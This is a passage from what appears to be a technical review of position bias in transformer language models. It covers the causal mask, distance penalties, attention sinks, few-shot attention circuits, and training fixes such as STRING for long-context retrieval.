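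Prompt length barely affects this calculation. The penalty also shrinks the terms for distant irrelevant tokens, so all the irrelevant tokens together never add more than about 100 to the softmax sum. The penalty therefore keeps attention to a nearby fact from being diluted, however long the prompt gets, but pushes attention to a distant fact towards zero. Under this penalty, a longer prompt weakens attention to early text because it moves that text further from the query.

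Over several layers, the penalty and the mask work against each other. Information from a token *x* places back can travel directly or stop at tokens in between. With two layers there is one possible stop, which can be at any of *x* + 1 positions, so a token 10 places back has 11 routes to the query. With three layers it has 66. The penalties along a route add up to the same total wherever the stops fall, which gives Wu and colleagues a cumulative share proportional to

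$$\binom{t+x}{x} e^{-xm}$$

for a network of *t* + 1 layers, up to constant factors that depend on the content. The number of routes rises with distance and the exponential falls, so the share peaks at a distance of about

$$x^{*} = \frac{t}{e^{m} - 1}$$

With a penalty of 0.1 per token, the peak lies about 10 tokens back from the query for two layers, 19 for three and 295 for thirty-two. Adding layers moves the peak towards the start of the prompt, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the query.

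The same model can therefore favour the start of a short prompt and neglect the start of a long one. If the whole prompt is shorter than the peak distance, the earliest text gets the largest share of attention. If the prompt is much longer, the earliest text is far past the peak, where the curve has fallen. This resembles Veseli and colleagues' finding that the advantage of the start collapsed in long inputs. It doesn't explain why the collapse came at about half of the context window in models whose windows differed sixteenfold, because the formula includes the number of layers and the penalty but not the window size.

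Rotary position embedding has no explicit penalty for distance, but Wu and colleagues show that it can act like a mild one. They assume that a model relies on the vector entries that rotate most slowly, as earlier measurements had suggested, and that the content of the query and key vectors points in almost the same direction. Attention weights then fall with the square of the distance, but gently, because the slowest rotation is typically about one ten-thousandth of a radian per token. The proof holds only up to half a turn, which takes about 31,000 tokens at that speed. Beyond that, the scores would begin to rise again. A model that rotates more slowly has a higher limit, but the result gives little guidance about the far end of a window that is longer than the limit.

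These formulas cannot produce a U-shaped accuracy curve. For both encodings, the share has a single peak, so the middle of the prompt can't be weaker than both ends. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the U came mainly from the training data. They trained small networks with one head per layer on prompts of eight item-label pairs and a query item, a layout close to a few-shot prompt. To measure bias, they put identical items at two positions and compared accuracy when the correct label was at the first position with accuracy when it was at the second.

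Some networks were trained on prompts where the answer could be anywhere. Without residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, these networks favored early items more strongly as depth increased from two layers to four and six. The decay mask clearly weakened this preference, and rotary embedding weakened it a little. A U-shaped pattern appeared in two-layer networks with a positional encoding when the answer in training always came first or last. When the answer could be anywhere, the pattern appeared only in deep networks with rotary embedding and residual connections. Residual connections also made the effect of depth irregular, and the theorems do not include them.

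### Residual connections and untrained networks

With a residual connection, a token's vector keeps part of its own information at every layer, which counteracts the drift toward the start. Suppose each line in the toy prompt keeps half of its old content at each layer and takes the other half from attention. After three layers, the shares in the query line's vector are 0.38 for the damp room, 0.22 for the host, 0.16 for breakfast and 0.24 for the query line itself, up from 0.02 without residual connections. The shares now form a U, but they rise again only at the query line. Breakfast, the example closest to the query, has the least influence.

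Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, solves this toy model exactly for any number of layers and very long prompts. The model describes a network before training, when the query and key vectors are random, all scores are close to zero, and each token spreads its attention almost evenly over itself and everything before it. Rotary embedding makes no difference at this stage, because rotating a random vector gives another random vector. If *x* is a token's position as a fraction of the prompt, *H* the number of layers and α the share that comes from attention, each earlier token's influence on the final one is

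$$\rho(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{H} w_k\,\frac{(-\ln x)^{k-1}}{(k-1)!}, \qquad w_k = \binom{H}{k}\,\alpha^{k}(1-\alpha)^{H-k}$$

Each term in the sum covers the information that went through attention in exactly *k* layers, and *w*<sub>k</sub> is that information's share of the total. The final token has an additional spike of influence of size (1 − α)<sup>H</sup>, because its own information can pass up through the residual connections without mixing with other tokens. For three layers of pure attention (α = 1), a token 1% of the way through the prompt has 10.6 times the average influence, a token halfway through has 0.24 times, and a token at 90% has 0.006 times.

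By the formula, influence falls from the start of the prompt until just before the final token, so the text closest to the query has the least influence. Chowdhury instead describes the low region as a dead zone in the middle. For an untrained network, the formula contradicts the idea that early examples fade.

Chowdhury tested the formula on the 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B model with random weights and a prompt of 2,048 tokens, measuring the gradient, which is how strongly a small change in each input token's vector changes the output at the last position. The formula's ranking of the positions matched the measured ranking almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99), and removing rotary embedding hardly changed the curve. Untrained GPT-2 models with 12 and 24 layers also had a U-shaped curve. These results are good evidence for the narrow claim that a U-shaped influence curve exists before training.

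There is less evidence for the further claim that training leaves the valley in place. Averaged over 200 texts, the highest influence in the trained version of Qwen2-0.5B was about a thousand times the lowest, compared with a hundred times before training. Chowdhury also trained the model from scratch, but only for 100 steps on 50 documents, and saw the valley deepen relative to the end. The trained version differed from the formula in a way that matters for examples, because its strong influence at the end had spread from the final token to the last 10 to 15% of the prompt, some 200 to 300 tokens. At least in this model, training added the advantage of text near the query.

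### Measured mixing in trained networks

If residual connections carry a fixed share of each layer's output, their effect weakens with depth. In the toy prompt, where that share is half, the query line's own contribution falls to about 0.00001 after 24 layers. If attention supplied only 5% of each layer's output, the contribution would still be 0.40. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how strongly each layer mixes. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) estimates this mixing strength, λ, in trained models from the length of the vectors before and after each attention step. For example, if the vectors have a combined length of 10 before the step and 10.5 after it, and the update has a length of 2, λ is (10.5 + 2 − 10)/(2 × 10.5), or about 0.12.

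Stacking causal layers provably moves influence towards the start of the prompt, while stronger residual connections and positional encodings that favour recent tokens move it towards the end. The proofs assume that, for any cut-off point in the prompt, an earlier token places at least as much of its attention before the cut-off as a later token does. In averages over many texts, at most one comparison in a million violated this condition for ALiBi models, and about 0.4% did for models with rotary embedding.

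Herasimchyk and colleagues also qualify the result that everything collapses onto the first token. Under similar assumptions about bounded matrices, the collapse happens only if the sum of the λ values grows to infinity as layers are added. A λ of 0.1 at every layer would meet this condition. If λ shrank as one over the square of the layer number, the sum would stay below 1.65, and later tokens would keep some influence however deep the network. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the result explains why they need not collapse but doesn't predict how close any particular network comes to collapsing.

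The evidence comes from ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, tested on three text collections. For each model, the error is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the one measured from gradients, as a fraction of the prompt. The average error was 0.62 for the attention-only calculation and 0.60 for a calculation that gave residual connections a fixed half share. With the measured λ values, it was 0.09, or about 23 tokens in a prompt of 256. The curves were broad and often U-shaped, with more influence for early and recent text than for the middle.

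In a further test, Herasimchyk and colleagues made the attention step stronger or weaker in six models. The theory correctly predicted the direction in which influence at the start and the end would change in all 24 comparisons. This is stronger evidence for the theory than the close fit, because the prediction could have failed.

Chowdhury objects that a theory cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of learning if it takes its mixing strengths from trained networks. The objection has limited force for ALiBi models, because Herasimchyk and colleagues set all content scores to zero, keep the fixed distance penalties, and take only λ from training. They can't do this for models with rotary embedding without also deleting the positional information, so they use attention patterns averaged over real text, which include whatever the model has learned. The evidence that architecture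 alone produces the curve is therefore weaker for rotary models, which are more common.

Chowdhury calls the U a structural inevitability. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, conclude that neither the causal mask nor residual connections force one. They find that the mask can raise the influence of early text, and residual connections can preserve an advantage that the end of the prompt already has at the output, but whether a U results depends on the weights, the data and the positions at which the output is read. Much of the disagreement comes from the set-ups. Chowdhury assumes even attention and looks only at the output of the final token, which gives the end an advantage, while Huan and Yuan allow any weights that meet their smoothness conditions. Huan and Yuan's more cautious conclusion applies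 to trained networks, because their attention is far from even.

### From influence to answers

The results disagree about which text is weakest, and only one of them predicts that early text fades as a prompt grows.

| Result | Main assumptions | Weakest text |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution (Bansal and colleagues) | One attention layer, many close competitors | No particular position |
| Causal mask over many layers (Wu and colleagues) | No residual connections, bounded matrices | The end |
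| Mask with a distance penalty (Wu and colleagues) | The same, with similar content scores | The start, in prompts much longer than the peak distance |
| Untrained network (Chowdhury) | Even attention, the same mixing at every layer | Just before the final token |
| Measured mixing (Herasimchyk and colleagues) | Ordered attention, mixing taken from trained models | Often the middle |

Training sets the attention scores, so a trained model can depart from any of these patterns. A head that has learned to score the right token far enough above the others will find it anywhere in the prompt, while a head that rarely had to attend far back during training may never learn to. The causal mask also can't account for differences between models that share it. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3 both generate text one token at a time under such a mask, yet in Liu and colleagues' experiments GPT-3.5-Turbo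 had a clear U-shaped curve and Claude-1.3 had an almost flat one. Queen and Zou found that the effect had largely disappeared, at the original prompt lengths, in models released since 2024, so the valley does not make retrieval from the middle impossible.

The curves from Herasimchyk and colleagues and from Chowdhury average over many ordinary texts, in which the next word seldom depends on a particular token in the middle. Middle tokens would therefore have low average influence even in a model that could find any fact there on request, so the curves don't measure retrieval. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between their curves and retrieval accuracy to future work.

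Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, found that recency bias grows with depth while a slight primacy bias fades. If stacking layers favours the start, we would expect the start to matter more in the upper layers of a trained model. But they measured each layer's importance separately, whereas the theorems concern the cumulative effect of all layers, so both can be true.

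The measured curves are also limited to prompts of 256 to 2,048 tokens. A token with a lead of 8 points would lose less than half of its weight to dilution at those lengths, and more than half once the prompt passes about 3,000 tokens. A curve measured on a short prompt may therefore change shape in a long one, but these calculations don't give the length at which that would happen in a particular model.

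## Measurements inside models: where attention goes and how examples are read

Each theoretical derivation assumed something about the attention scores that may not hold in a trained model. Researchers can instead record the attention weights while a trained model processes a prompt, or alter one part of the computation and see how the answer changes. The most conspicuous pattern in these recordings is that a single token at the very start of the prompt often receives a large share of the attention weight.

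### The first token

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) discovered attention sinks while trying to keep a chatbot running through conversations longer than its context window (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*). A model stores the key and value vectors of every token it has processed, so the store grows with the conversation. The simplest remedy is to keep only the most recent vectors. When they tried this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, the model's predictions collapsed once the first tokens' vectors were deleted. They measured the damage as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among.

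| What the model kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| The first 4 tokens and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4 tokens, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Line breaks worked almost as well as the book's opening words, so the first tokens matter for their position and hardly for their meaning. Xiao and colleagues trace this to softmax, which forces an attention head to put its spare weight somewhere. Only the first tokens are visible from almost every position in the text, so models easily learn to put the weight there. Models depend on these tokens to different degrees. Without them, Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from about 12 to 18, while MPT-7B's rose from 15 to 460.

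The same experiment shows that a model can attend heavily to the first token without using the early text that follows it. By the end of the book, the repaired model had access to about 1,000 of the 65,000 tokens. It still predicted the next token well, and its heads still used the first token as a sink, but it could no longer access a fact from the middle of the first chapter. Averaging the sink's attention weight with those of its neighbours would therefore overstate how much the model attends to early text.

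Attention sinks are very strong in large models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds 0.8. These made up 46% of heads in the Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Counts of this kind tend to fall as texts get longer, according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), so the shares may be lower in very long prompts.

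Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the vectors can become so alike that the model can no longer tell them apart. A head that attends to the first token adds almost nothing, because that token's value vector is short, and each token's own vector passes on through the residual connection. One head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B attends to the preceding token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text marker. When the researchers removed this marker, the effect of changing a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further through the model.

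Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give a partly competing explanation, that heads specialising in nearby text use the sink to ignore distant text. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, and in the standard version 46% of heads had strong sinks. The share fell to 13% when they left the first 1,024 positions of every text out of the training objective, and to 6.4% when they added a learned gate that lets each head scale down its own output. Perplexity was 10.1 in all three versions.

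These results count against Barbero and colleagues' stronger claim, that sinks are necessary for learning from long texts. The two groups also disagree about whether the length of the training texts affects sinks. Barbero and colleagues' small models formed almost no sinks when trained on 128-token texts and many more when trained on longer ones. In Sun and colleagues' models, the sink share stayed between 42% and 46% whether the longest texts had 256 tokens or 4,096. Sun and colleagues trained much larger models on twenty times as many tokens, which may account for the difference. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), weakening the sink moderately improved results, but removing it altogether worsened them. A model may be able to do without a sink only if it has some other way to switch a head off.

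Under either explanation, a head's attention to the first token has almost no effect on its output, so a high weight there does not show that early text matters. Removing the sink also does not necessarily make a model use its input more evenly. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained four tiny models and found that the weight on the first token and the accuracy gap between early and late facts changed independently. These models have only about a million parameters each, so they are weak evidence about large ones. Adding a gate also did not reduce the sink in them, as it had in larger models.

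### Importance at each layer

Raw attention weights are a poor measure of how much a model uses a token, so Rahimi and colleagues measured layer conductance, which estimates how much of the final prediction passes through each token's vector at a given layer. For GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, they slid a ten-word window along eight texts so that each word they scored occupied all ten positions. This separates the effect of a position from the effect of the words that tend to appear there.

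The last two words of a window accounted for 30 to 40% of the importance in the early layers, compared with the 20% expected if every position counted equally. In the final layer, the last word alone accounted for nearly all of it. The first two words accounted for more than 25% in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, and less in later layers. Shuffling the words of a text left these profiles almost unchanged, with correlations above 0.99, so they come from the model and depend little on sentence structure. With 50-word windows, importance also dipped in the middle.

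A model computes its prediction from the last token's final vector alone, so all the importance at the top layer has to be there. By then, information from earlier words has either moved into that vector or been lost, and conductance measured at the top layer can't distinguish the two. The rise in recency is therefore limited evidence that the model neglects earlier words. The early layers are more informative, and there the lean towards recent words is moderate. The measurements also come from ordinary next-word prediction in very short texts, where the most recent words usually matter most. In a prompt made of examples, text further back can also help with the prediction.

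### A label token as a memory slot

Gao and Gao traced the computation that runs from the examples to the answer in three small models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using the versions without chat training. Their main prompts have twelve examples, six for each of two labels, and are only about 150 tokens long. They score a prompt by its margin, which is the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability minus the natural logarithm of the other label's probability, measured in nats. A margin of zero means that the model gives both labels the same probability, one nat means that it gives the correct label about 2.7 times the probability of the other, and two nats means about 7.4 times. Differences between attention scores, given in points so far, are also measured in nats.

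Most of their evidence comes from pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one place. They run the model on both prompts, copy selected vectors from one run into the other, and measure how much of the difference in the answer the copied vectors reproduce.

In the sample prompt about hotel reviews, the word "negative" after the damp room would hold both the label itself and the fact that the sentence before it was a complaint. Gao and Gao call such a label token a slot, by analogy with a memory cell. Attention heads find the slot by the sentence's class, which is in the slot's key vector, and copy the label, which is in its value vector. To test this, the researchers swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, which reverses the correct answer. In Qwen, the value vectors at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of the resulting change. When they instead kept the labels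 and replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, the key vectors at the same places carried 2.35 of the 2.87 nats by which the margin moved. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class hardly moved the margin, so the slot passes on the class of an example and little else.

At the final arrow, about ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the query's class with the stored keys and copy the labels that match. A single reader scores matching labels only 0.2 to 0.4 nats above the others, and no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so the model has to sum over many. Disabling twenty readers together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, whereas disabling twenty random heads from the same layers changed almost nothing.

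This kind of lookup can fail for reasons unrelated to position. The models never learned some rules from the examples, such as one based on a word's third letter, because no layer represents that feature in a form the heads can copy into a slot. When the researchers wrote the missing class information into the slots by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% (chance) to 71%. Gao and Gao found that adding examples does not help with this kind of rule.

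### The gate

Most text contains no examples, and a model that copied a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. In the models Gao and Gao studied, the readers therefore attend to the first token, the attention sink, until something in the prompt shifts their attention. Sixteen heads in the early layers of Qwen detect whether any label has occurred twice. Other heads pass this signal to the final arrow, where it lowers the score that the readers compute for the first token. One reader put 0.91 of its attention on the first token in prompts with four different labels, but only 0.21 in prompts with two labels, each used twice.

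The researchers also added the signal by hand to prompts in which no label repeats. In three strong readers, this lowered the sink's score relative to the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 nats, which multiplied a matching label's weight relative to the sink's by 6 to 38.

The gate affects how to interpret a curve of accuracy against the number of examples. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one example per label, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Part of the early jump may come from the gate opening, which requires a repeated label, rather than from anything the second example adds about the classes. Llama's gate is much weaker than Qwen's: in prompts without a repeated label, Llama answered with one of the prompt's labels 67% of the time, compared with 10% for Qwen.

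Gao and Gao also trained small transformers from scratch on a version of the task. A gate appeared only when the training data penalised copying a label in prompts where no label had repeated. In Qwen and SmolLM3, which add no start-of-text marker, the attention sink is the first word of the first example. Replacing its value vector with the one from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.5 nats, so the vector has some effect. The heads still attend to that word by default, whichever review it begins.

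### A fixed budget for matching examples

A reader's attention is an ordinary softmax, so Gao and Gao could write down the share that should go to the examples whose class matches the query:

$$m = \frac{k\,e^{L}}{k\,e^{L} + (N - k) + R + e^{S}}$$

Here *m* is the reader's total weight on the matching labels, *N* is the number of examples and *k* is the number that match. *L* is the reader's score for a matching label, and *S* is its score for the first token, the sink. Both scores are relative to the score of a non-matching label, which is set to zero, so each non-matching label adds 1 to the denominator. The remaining prompt tokens together add *R*. The formula is the dilution calculation from the theory, with the competing tokens sorted into groups.

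Each head has three constants, *L*, *S* and *R*, but the data can determine only two quantities because *S* and *R* appear only in a sum. When fitted to twelve-example prompts with two to six classes, the equation came within 0.1 of the measured weight for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. With the same constants, it also predicted the weights fairly well in prompts with one example per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

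The equation failed on prompts with eighteen examples. The median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and for more than nine heads in ten the equation predicted too much attention to the matching labels. In a hypothetical reader where *e* to the power *L* is 3, a matching label gets three times the weight of a non-matching one. If the sink and the remaining tokens together add 76 to the denominator, the total on the matching labels with twelve examples, six of them matching, is 18/(18 + 6 + 76), or 0.18. With eighteen examples, nine of them matching, the equation predicts 27/(27 + 9 + 76), or 0.24. One of Qwen's actual readers put 0.18 of its attention on six matching labels and 0.19 on nine.

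| | Six matching examples | Nine matching examples |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight, invented reader under the equation | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Total weight, measured in the real reader | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Weight per example, invented reader | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| Weight per example, real reader | 0.030 | 0.021 |

The real reader gives a nearly fixed total of attention to matching labels, and this total is split among more labels as examples are added. Its attention on the sink, the first token, was also nearly constant. The sharpest readers in Qwen kept 0.34 to 0.36 of their attention there at both prompt lengths, and those in Llama kept 0.42 to 0.45. Gao and Gao describe this constancy but have not yet explained it.

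The number of useful examples depends more on the total attention they receive than on each example's share. If all the matching examples have the same label, their value vectors are nearly alike, so the reader head's output depends on the sum of their attention weights. Going from six matching examples to nine raised that sum by about 6%, so the extra examples changed the output little. This happens without any preference for late examples over early ones, and it does no harm because the answer still gets the total attention. The smaller share would hurt in a task where only one or two examples are relevant to the query and the heads can't single them out. If the total stayed at 0.19 for 100 matching examples, each would get 0.0019 on average, but nobody has measured these heads at that length.

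### Readers that favour late examples, and brakes

The fixed budget applies to the total attention on the matching examples. Within that total, Gao and Gao's readers give more weight to late examples. The score they give a label rises by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first slot to the last, so the last example gets 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of an otherwise equal first one. If the score rose evenly by 0.85 nats over twelve examples, the first would get 5% of the weight on the labels and the last 12%, compared with 8% each under equal weighting.

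That slope is mild, but its effect is larger than the effect of a matching label on a single reader. A reader that scores matching labels 0.3 nats higher than non-matching ones, and the last slot 0.85 nats higher than the first, would give a non-matching label in the last slot about 1.7 times the weight of a matching label in the first.

The models largely correct for this with about two dozen heads that push against the most recent label, which Gao and Gao call brakes. Disabling all 24 brakes in Qwen raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads. The brakes therefore lower the model's confidence somewhat on average, but they also make its answers depend less on the order of the list. How they develop is unclear. Gao and Gao expected that fine-tuning Qwen on prompts with many examples would strengthen the brakes, but disabling them had about the same effect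 whether the fine-tuning prompts had many examples or few.

With the brakes in place, shuffling the twelve examples left the average margin unchanged but moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the individual prompts. The average margin in one set of twelve-example prompts was 0.68 nats, which makes the correct label about twice as probable as the other. A drop of one nat would bring that margin to −0.32, making the wrong label about 1.4 times as probable as the correct one. The average doesn't change because gains on some prompts roughly offset losses on others. An experimenter who reports only mean accuracy over many shuffled prompts could therefore conclude that order has no effect, even though reordering the examples in a single prompt may change the answer.

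### What the examples do to one another

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a different group of heads, which together produce a function vector. This vector represents the task as a whole, such as "give the capital of this country". Adding it to the model's computation for a prompt without examples tends to make the model perform the task. Wang and colleagues found that the function vector of a prompt with several examples is close to a weighted sum of the vectors that each example produces alone, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925.

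To find out what sets the weights, they compared the intact model with a version in which they had cut all attention between examples, so that each example was processed without reference to earlier ones. The cut version gave later examples more weight. With three examples, the intact model favoured recent ones about as strongly, but with ten, its centre of attention lay about 0.4 to 0.6 of an example position earlier than in the cut version. Attention stayed spread almost evenly over the examples. Letting examples build on one another thus weakened the recency bias as the list grew, but did not turn it into a preference for early examples.

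The interaction between examples could roughly cancel Gao and Gao's slope, since this shift is close to the size required. If scores rise evenly by 0.5 nats over ten examples, the centre of attention lies about 0.46 places later than it would under equal weights. The comparison is rough because the two studies concern different heads in different models. The near-even spread doesn't prove that the slope has gone, either. Wang and colleagues measured the spread as entropy, on a scale where 1 means perfectly equal weights, and values stayed above 0.95. The twelve-example slope of 0.85 nats worked out above would score about 0.99, even though it gives the last example more than twice the weight of the first.

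An example's content could outweigh its position. In one task the model had to put present-tense verbs into the past tense. Two thirds of the examples were verbs like "let", whose past tense looks the same, so they also fit a rule of copying the word. Only examples such as "make: made" showed that copying was wrong. In ten-example prompts with three of these revealing examples, the three got 32% of the attention on examples when Wang and colleagues cut the links between examples, which is about their proportional share, and 61% in the intact model. The revealing examples were third, sixth and ninth, so being late in the list can't explain the gain.

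The readers in Gao and Gao's study weight examples by how well they match the query, while the heads in Wang and colleagues' study weight them mainly by how clearly they reveal the task. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. When every input follows one rule, any clear example is enough, but a model that has to pick between two labels needs examples from the query's own class. In both cases attention is divided among the examples, so adding more of the same kind mostly repeats information already in the weighted sum. Wang and colleagues suggest this as one reason why accuracy levels off as examples accumulate, but they did not test it.

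### Small models and short lists

Nearly all these measurements come from small models and very short prompts, except the counts of attention sinks, which extend to a model with 405 billion parameters. Gao and Gao worked mainly with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and found the same kinds of heads in models of 0.6 to 8 billion. Wang and colleagues' largest model has 27 billion. Neither study used more than twenty examples. Gao and Gao used eighteen to test the equation, and Wang and colleagues used twenty in a preliminary check on two tasks, which supported the weighted sum but did not extend the attention measurements. The tasks ask for a single label or word. When Gao and Gao replaced their invented labels with words that name the classes, such as "animal" and "food", nearly half of the margin came from what the words mean, which the circuit does not account for.

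The use of short lists matters most when extrapolating the slope towards late examples to long prompts. The score rises by 0.85 nats over twelve examples, or about 0.08 nats per example. If it kept climbing at that rate, the last of 100 examples would get about 2,000 times the weight of the first, and early examples would hardly count. If the total rise stayed at 0.85 nats however long the list, the last example would get 2.3 times the weight of the first, and position would matter little. Dangal and Shakya found that average attention weight levels off after 40 to 50 tokens, which points towards the second possibility, but their result concerns ordinary text and averages over all heads. The heads that read the examples have not been measured on long enough lists to decide between the two.

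## Experiments that change training or attention

Attention weights and accuracy often vary in similar ways along a prompt, but a third factor, such as the training data, could affect both. Changing the training or the attention directly can show whether either one matters. Even a fix that works leaves some doubt about the original cause, because it may compensate for a problem that started elsewhere, and many fixes change more than their target.

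### How often training reaches far back

An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, trace the weak use of early text to a lack of practice. Rotary embedding encodes only distances, so a model has to learn to use each distance from the pairs of tokens that lie that far apart. A sequence of *L* tokens contains *L* − *d* pairs at distance *d*. For 128,000 tokens, the counts are:

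| Distance | Pairs at exactly this distance | Share of all pairs at this distance or further |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 127,000 | 98% |
| 64,000 | 64,000 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 28,000 | 5% |
| 127,999 | 1 | almost 0% |

The longest distance occurs once, when the last token attends to the first. Within one long document the imbalance is moderate, since a distance of 100,000 still occurs more than a fifth as often as a distance of 1,000. The larger shortage arises because most documents are short. For a whole training corpus *C*, the count is

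$$f(d) = \sum_{s \in C} \max(|s| - d,\ 0)$$

where |*s*| is the length of sequence *s*, so a sequence shorter than *d* adds nothing. Suppose a corpus has one document of 128,000 tokens and 12,672 documents of 1,000 tokens. A distance of 100 occurs about 11.5 million times in it, and a distance of 100,000 still occurs 28,000 times, about 400 times less often.

To test whether these counts matter, An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same public text, one with a window of about 2,000 tokens and the other with about 4,000. At regular intervals during training, they hid four six-digit numbers in filler text and lengthened the text until the model could no longer find two of them. The model with the larger window could handle 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But both reached 1,280 tokens after that distance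 had occurred about 100 billion times in their training. This suggests that how often a distance occurs in training matters more than the size of the window. However, there were only two small models, and a model trained often on distances of 1,280 tokens has also been trained often on distances of 1,200, so the experiment can't show that each distance needs its own training.

The fix, called STRING, needs no training. It relabels distances while the model runs, so that far-off tokens get distances the model was well trained on. In a sequence of nine tokens, the last token's distances to the others and itself are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. STRING subtracts 3 from every distance of 3 or more, which gives 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0 and removes the rare distances 6, 7 and 8. In a real model, the shift is a third of the window. STRING then adds 128 to the shifted distances, so that they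 are all larger than the distances of the nearest 128 tokens. With a window of 128,000, a token 100,000 places back gets a distance of about 57,500.

Across seven open models, the average score on the four-number test rose from 67.8% to 85.7%. Llama-3.1-8B went from 66% to 95%. At 128,000 tokens on RULER, a benchmark of 13 synthetic tasks, Llama-3.1-70B rose from 66.6 to 81.7 and Qwen2-72B from 53.7 to 84.6. On InfiniteBench, Llama-3.1-70B gained an average of 11.6 points over nine tasks, but about 70% of that gain came from one task, looking up the value for a given key, where its score rose from 2% to 76%.

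STRING doesn't change the model's weights or the number of competing tokens, so attention dilution through length alone can't explain the failures it repaired. The models could retrieve the distant text once STRING made it look nearer. Whether they had failed for lack of practice at long distances is less certain. STRING makes every token more than a third of the window away look nearer, including many at well-practised distances. If rotary embedding mildly penalises distance, as Wu and colleagues derived, STRING would help for that reason too. The skew in training towards short distances also can't be the whole explanation, because it is equally strong in Llama-3-8B, which has a window of 8,000 tokens and scored 99.8% without any fix. The absolute number of exposures to long distances would have to be what matters, which is plausible because developers often add long documents only in a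 late and fairly short stage of training.

Later work accepts that long distances are undertrained and looks more closely at how to fix this. According to the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's models with million-token windows, distant tokens in natural text are only weakly linked, because nearby words are usually enough to predict the next one. A model can therefore see many pairs of distant tokens in training and learn little from them. The developers added synthetic tasks, such as finding a paragraph by its keywords, and lengthened the training sequences in five stages. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) cites undertrained distances as one reason advertised windows overstate how much context models can use. It adds that training with a longer window pushes a model to rely more on its context and less on knowledge stored in its weights.

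In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the window of a production model, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. They trained it on a further 200 billion tokens, three quarters of them from documents longer than 32,000 tokens. After about 50 billion tokens, the model found a hidden sentence every time. Its perplexity on the answer kept falling until about 150 billion, so the pass-or-fail test did not detect the last two thirds of the improvement period. The training also reduced a weakness on facts 30 to 80% of the way through the input.

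That last result only partly supports the distance count. More training over long distances did help, although Liang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same amount of short text. The count also predicts that models should do worst with information at the start of a long input, which is furthest from the question. An and colleagues did find most failures in the first third of the input, but Hunyuan did worst in the middle, so something else must have helped it at the start.

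### Training on memory tasks

A developer can change how often the right answer depends on text a given distance back, as well as how often that distance occurs. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, controlled this dependence with two tasks from the psychology of human memory. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns.

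In free recall, the model has to output every noun, in any order, so during training it has to recall nouns from all positions equally. In running span, it has to output the last *n* nouns, with *n* drawn at random from 1 to 7. Every running-span trial requires the last noun, one in seven requires the seventh from the end, and none requires the first 57.

| Training task | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
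| Free recall | Recall starts at the beginning of the list and runs forward |
| Running span | Recall is better for nouns closer to the end |
| Both together | GPT-2 has U-shaped accuracy; Llama is almost perfect but starts from both ends |

The running-span result is easier to explain, because the models became good at the task they were trained on. Free recall did not require the models to favor the start of the list, so their preference for it must have another source. That preference mainly affected where they began, since they recalled nearly all the nouns.

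To find out why GPT-2 favours the start of a list, Salvatore and colleagues also trained a recurrent network and T5 on free recall. The recurrent network, which processes a list from left to right, had the same preference, but T5, a transformer that processes its input in both directions, did not. This fits the theory that the causal mask favours early text, though T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways too. They also disrupted the attention layers that contained strong attention sinks. Free recall got worse, most of all at the start of the list, while running span hardly changed. In the combined task, GPT-2 lost its U-shaped curve. Disrupting a whole layer removes more than its sink, but disrupting attention to other positions had only local effects.

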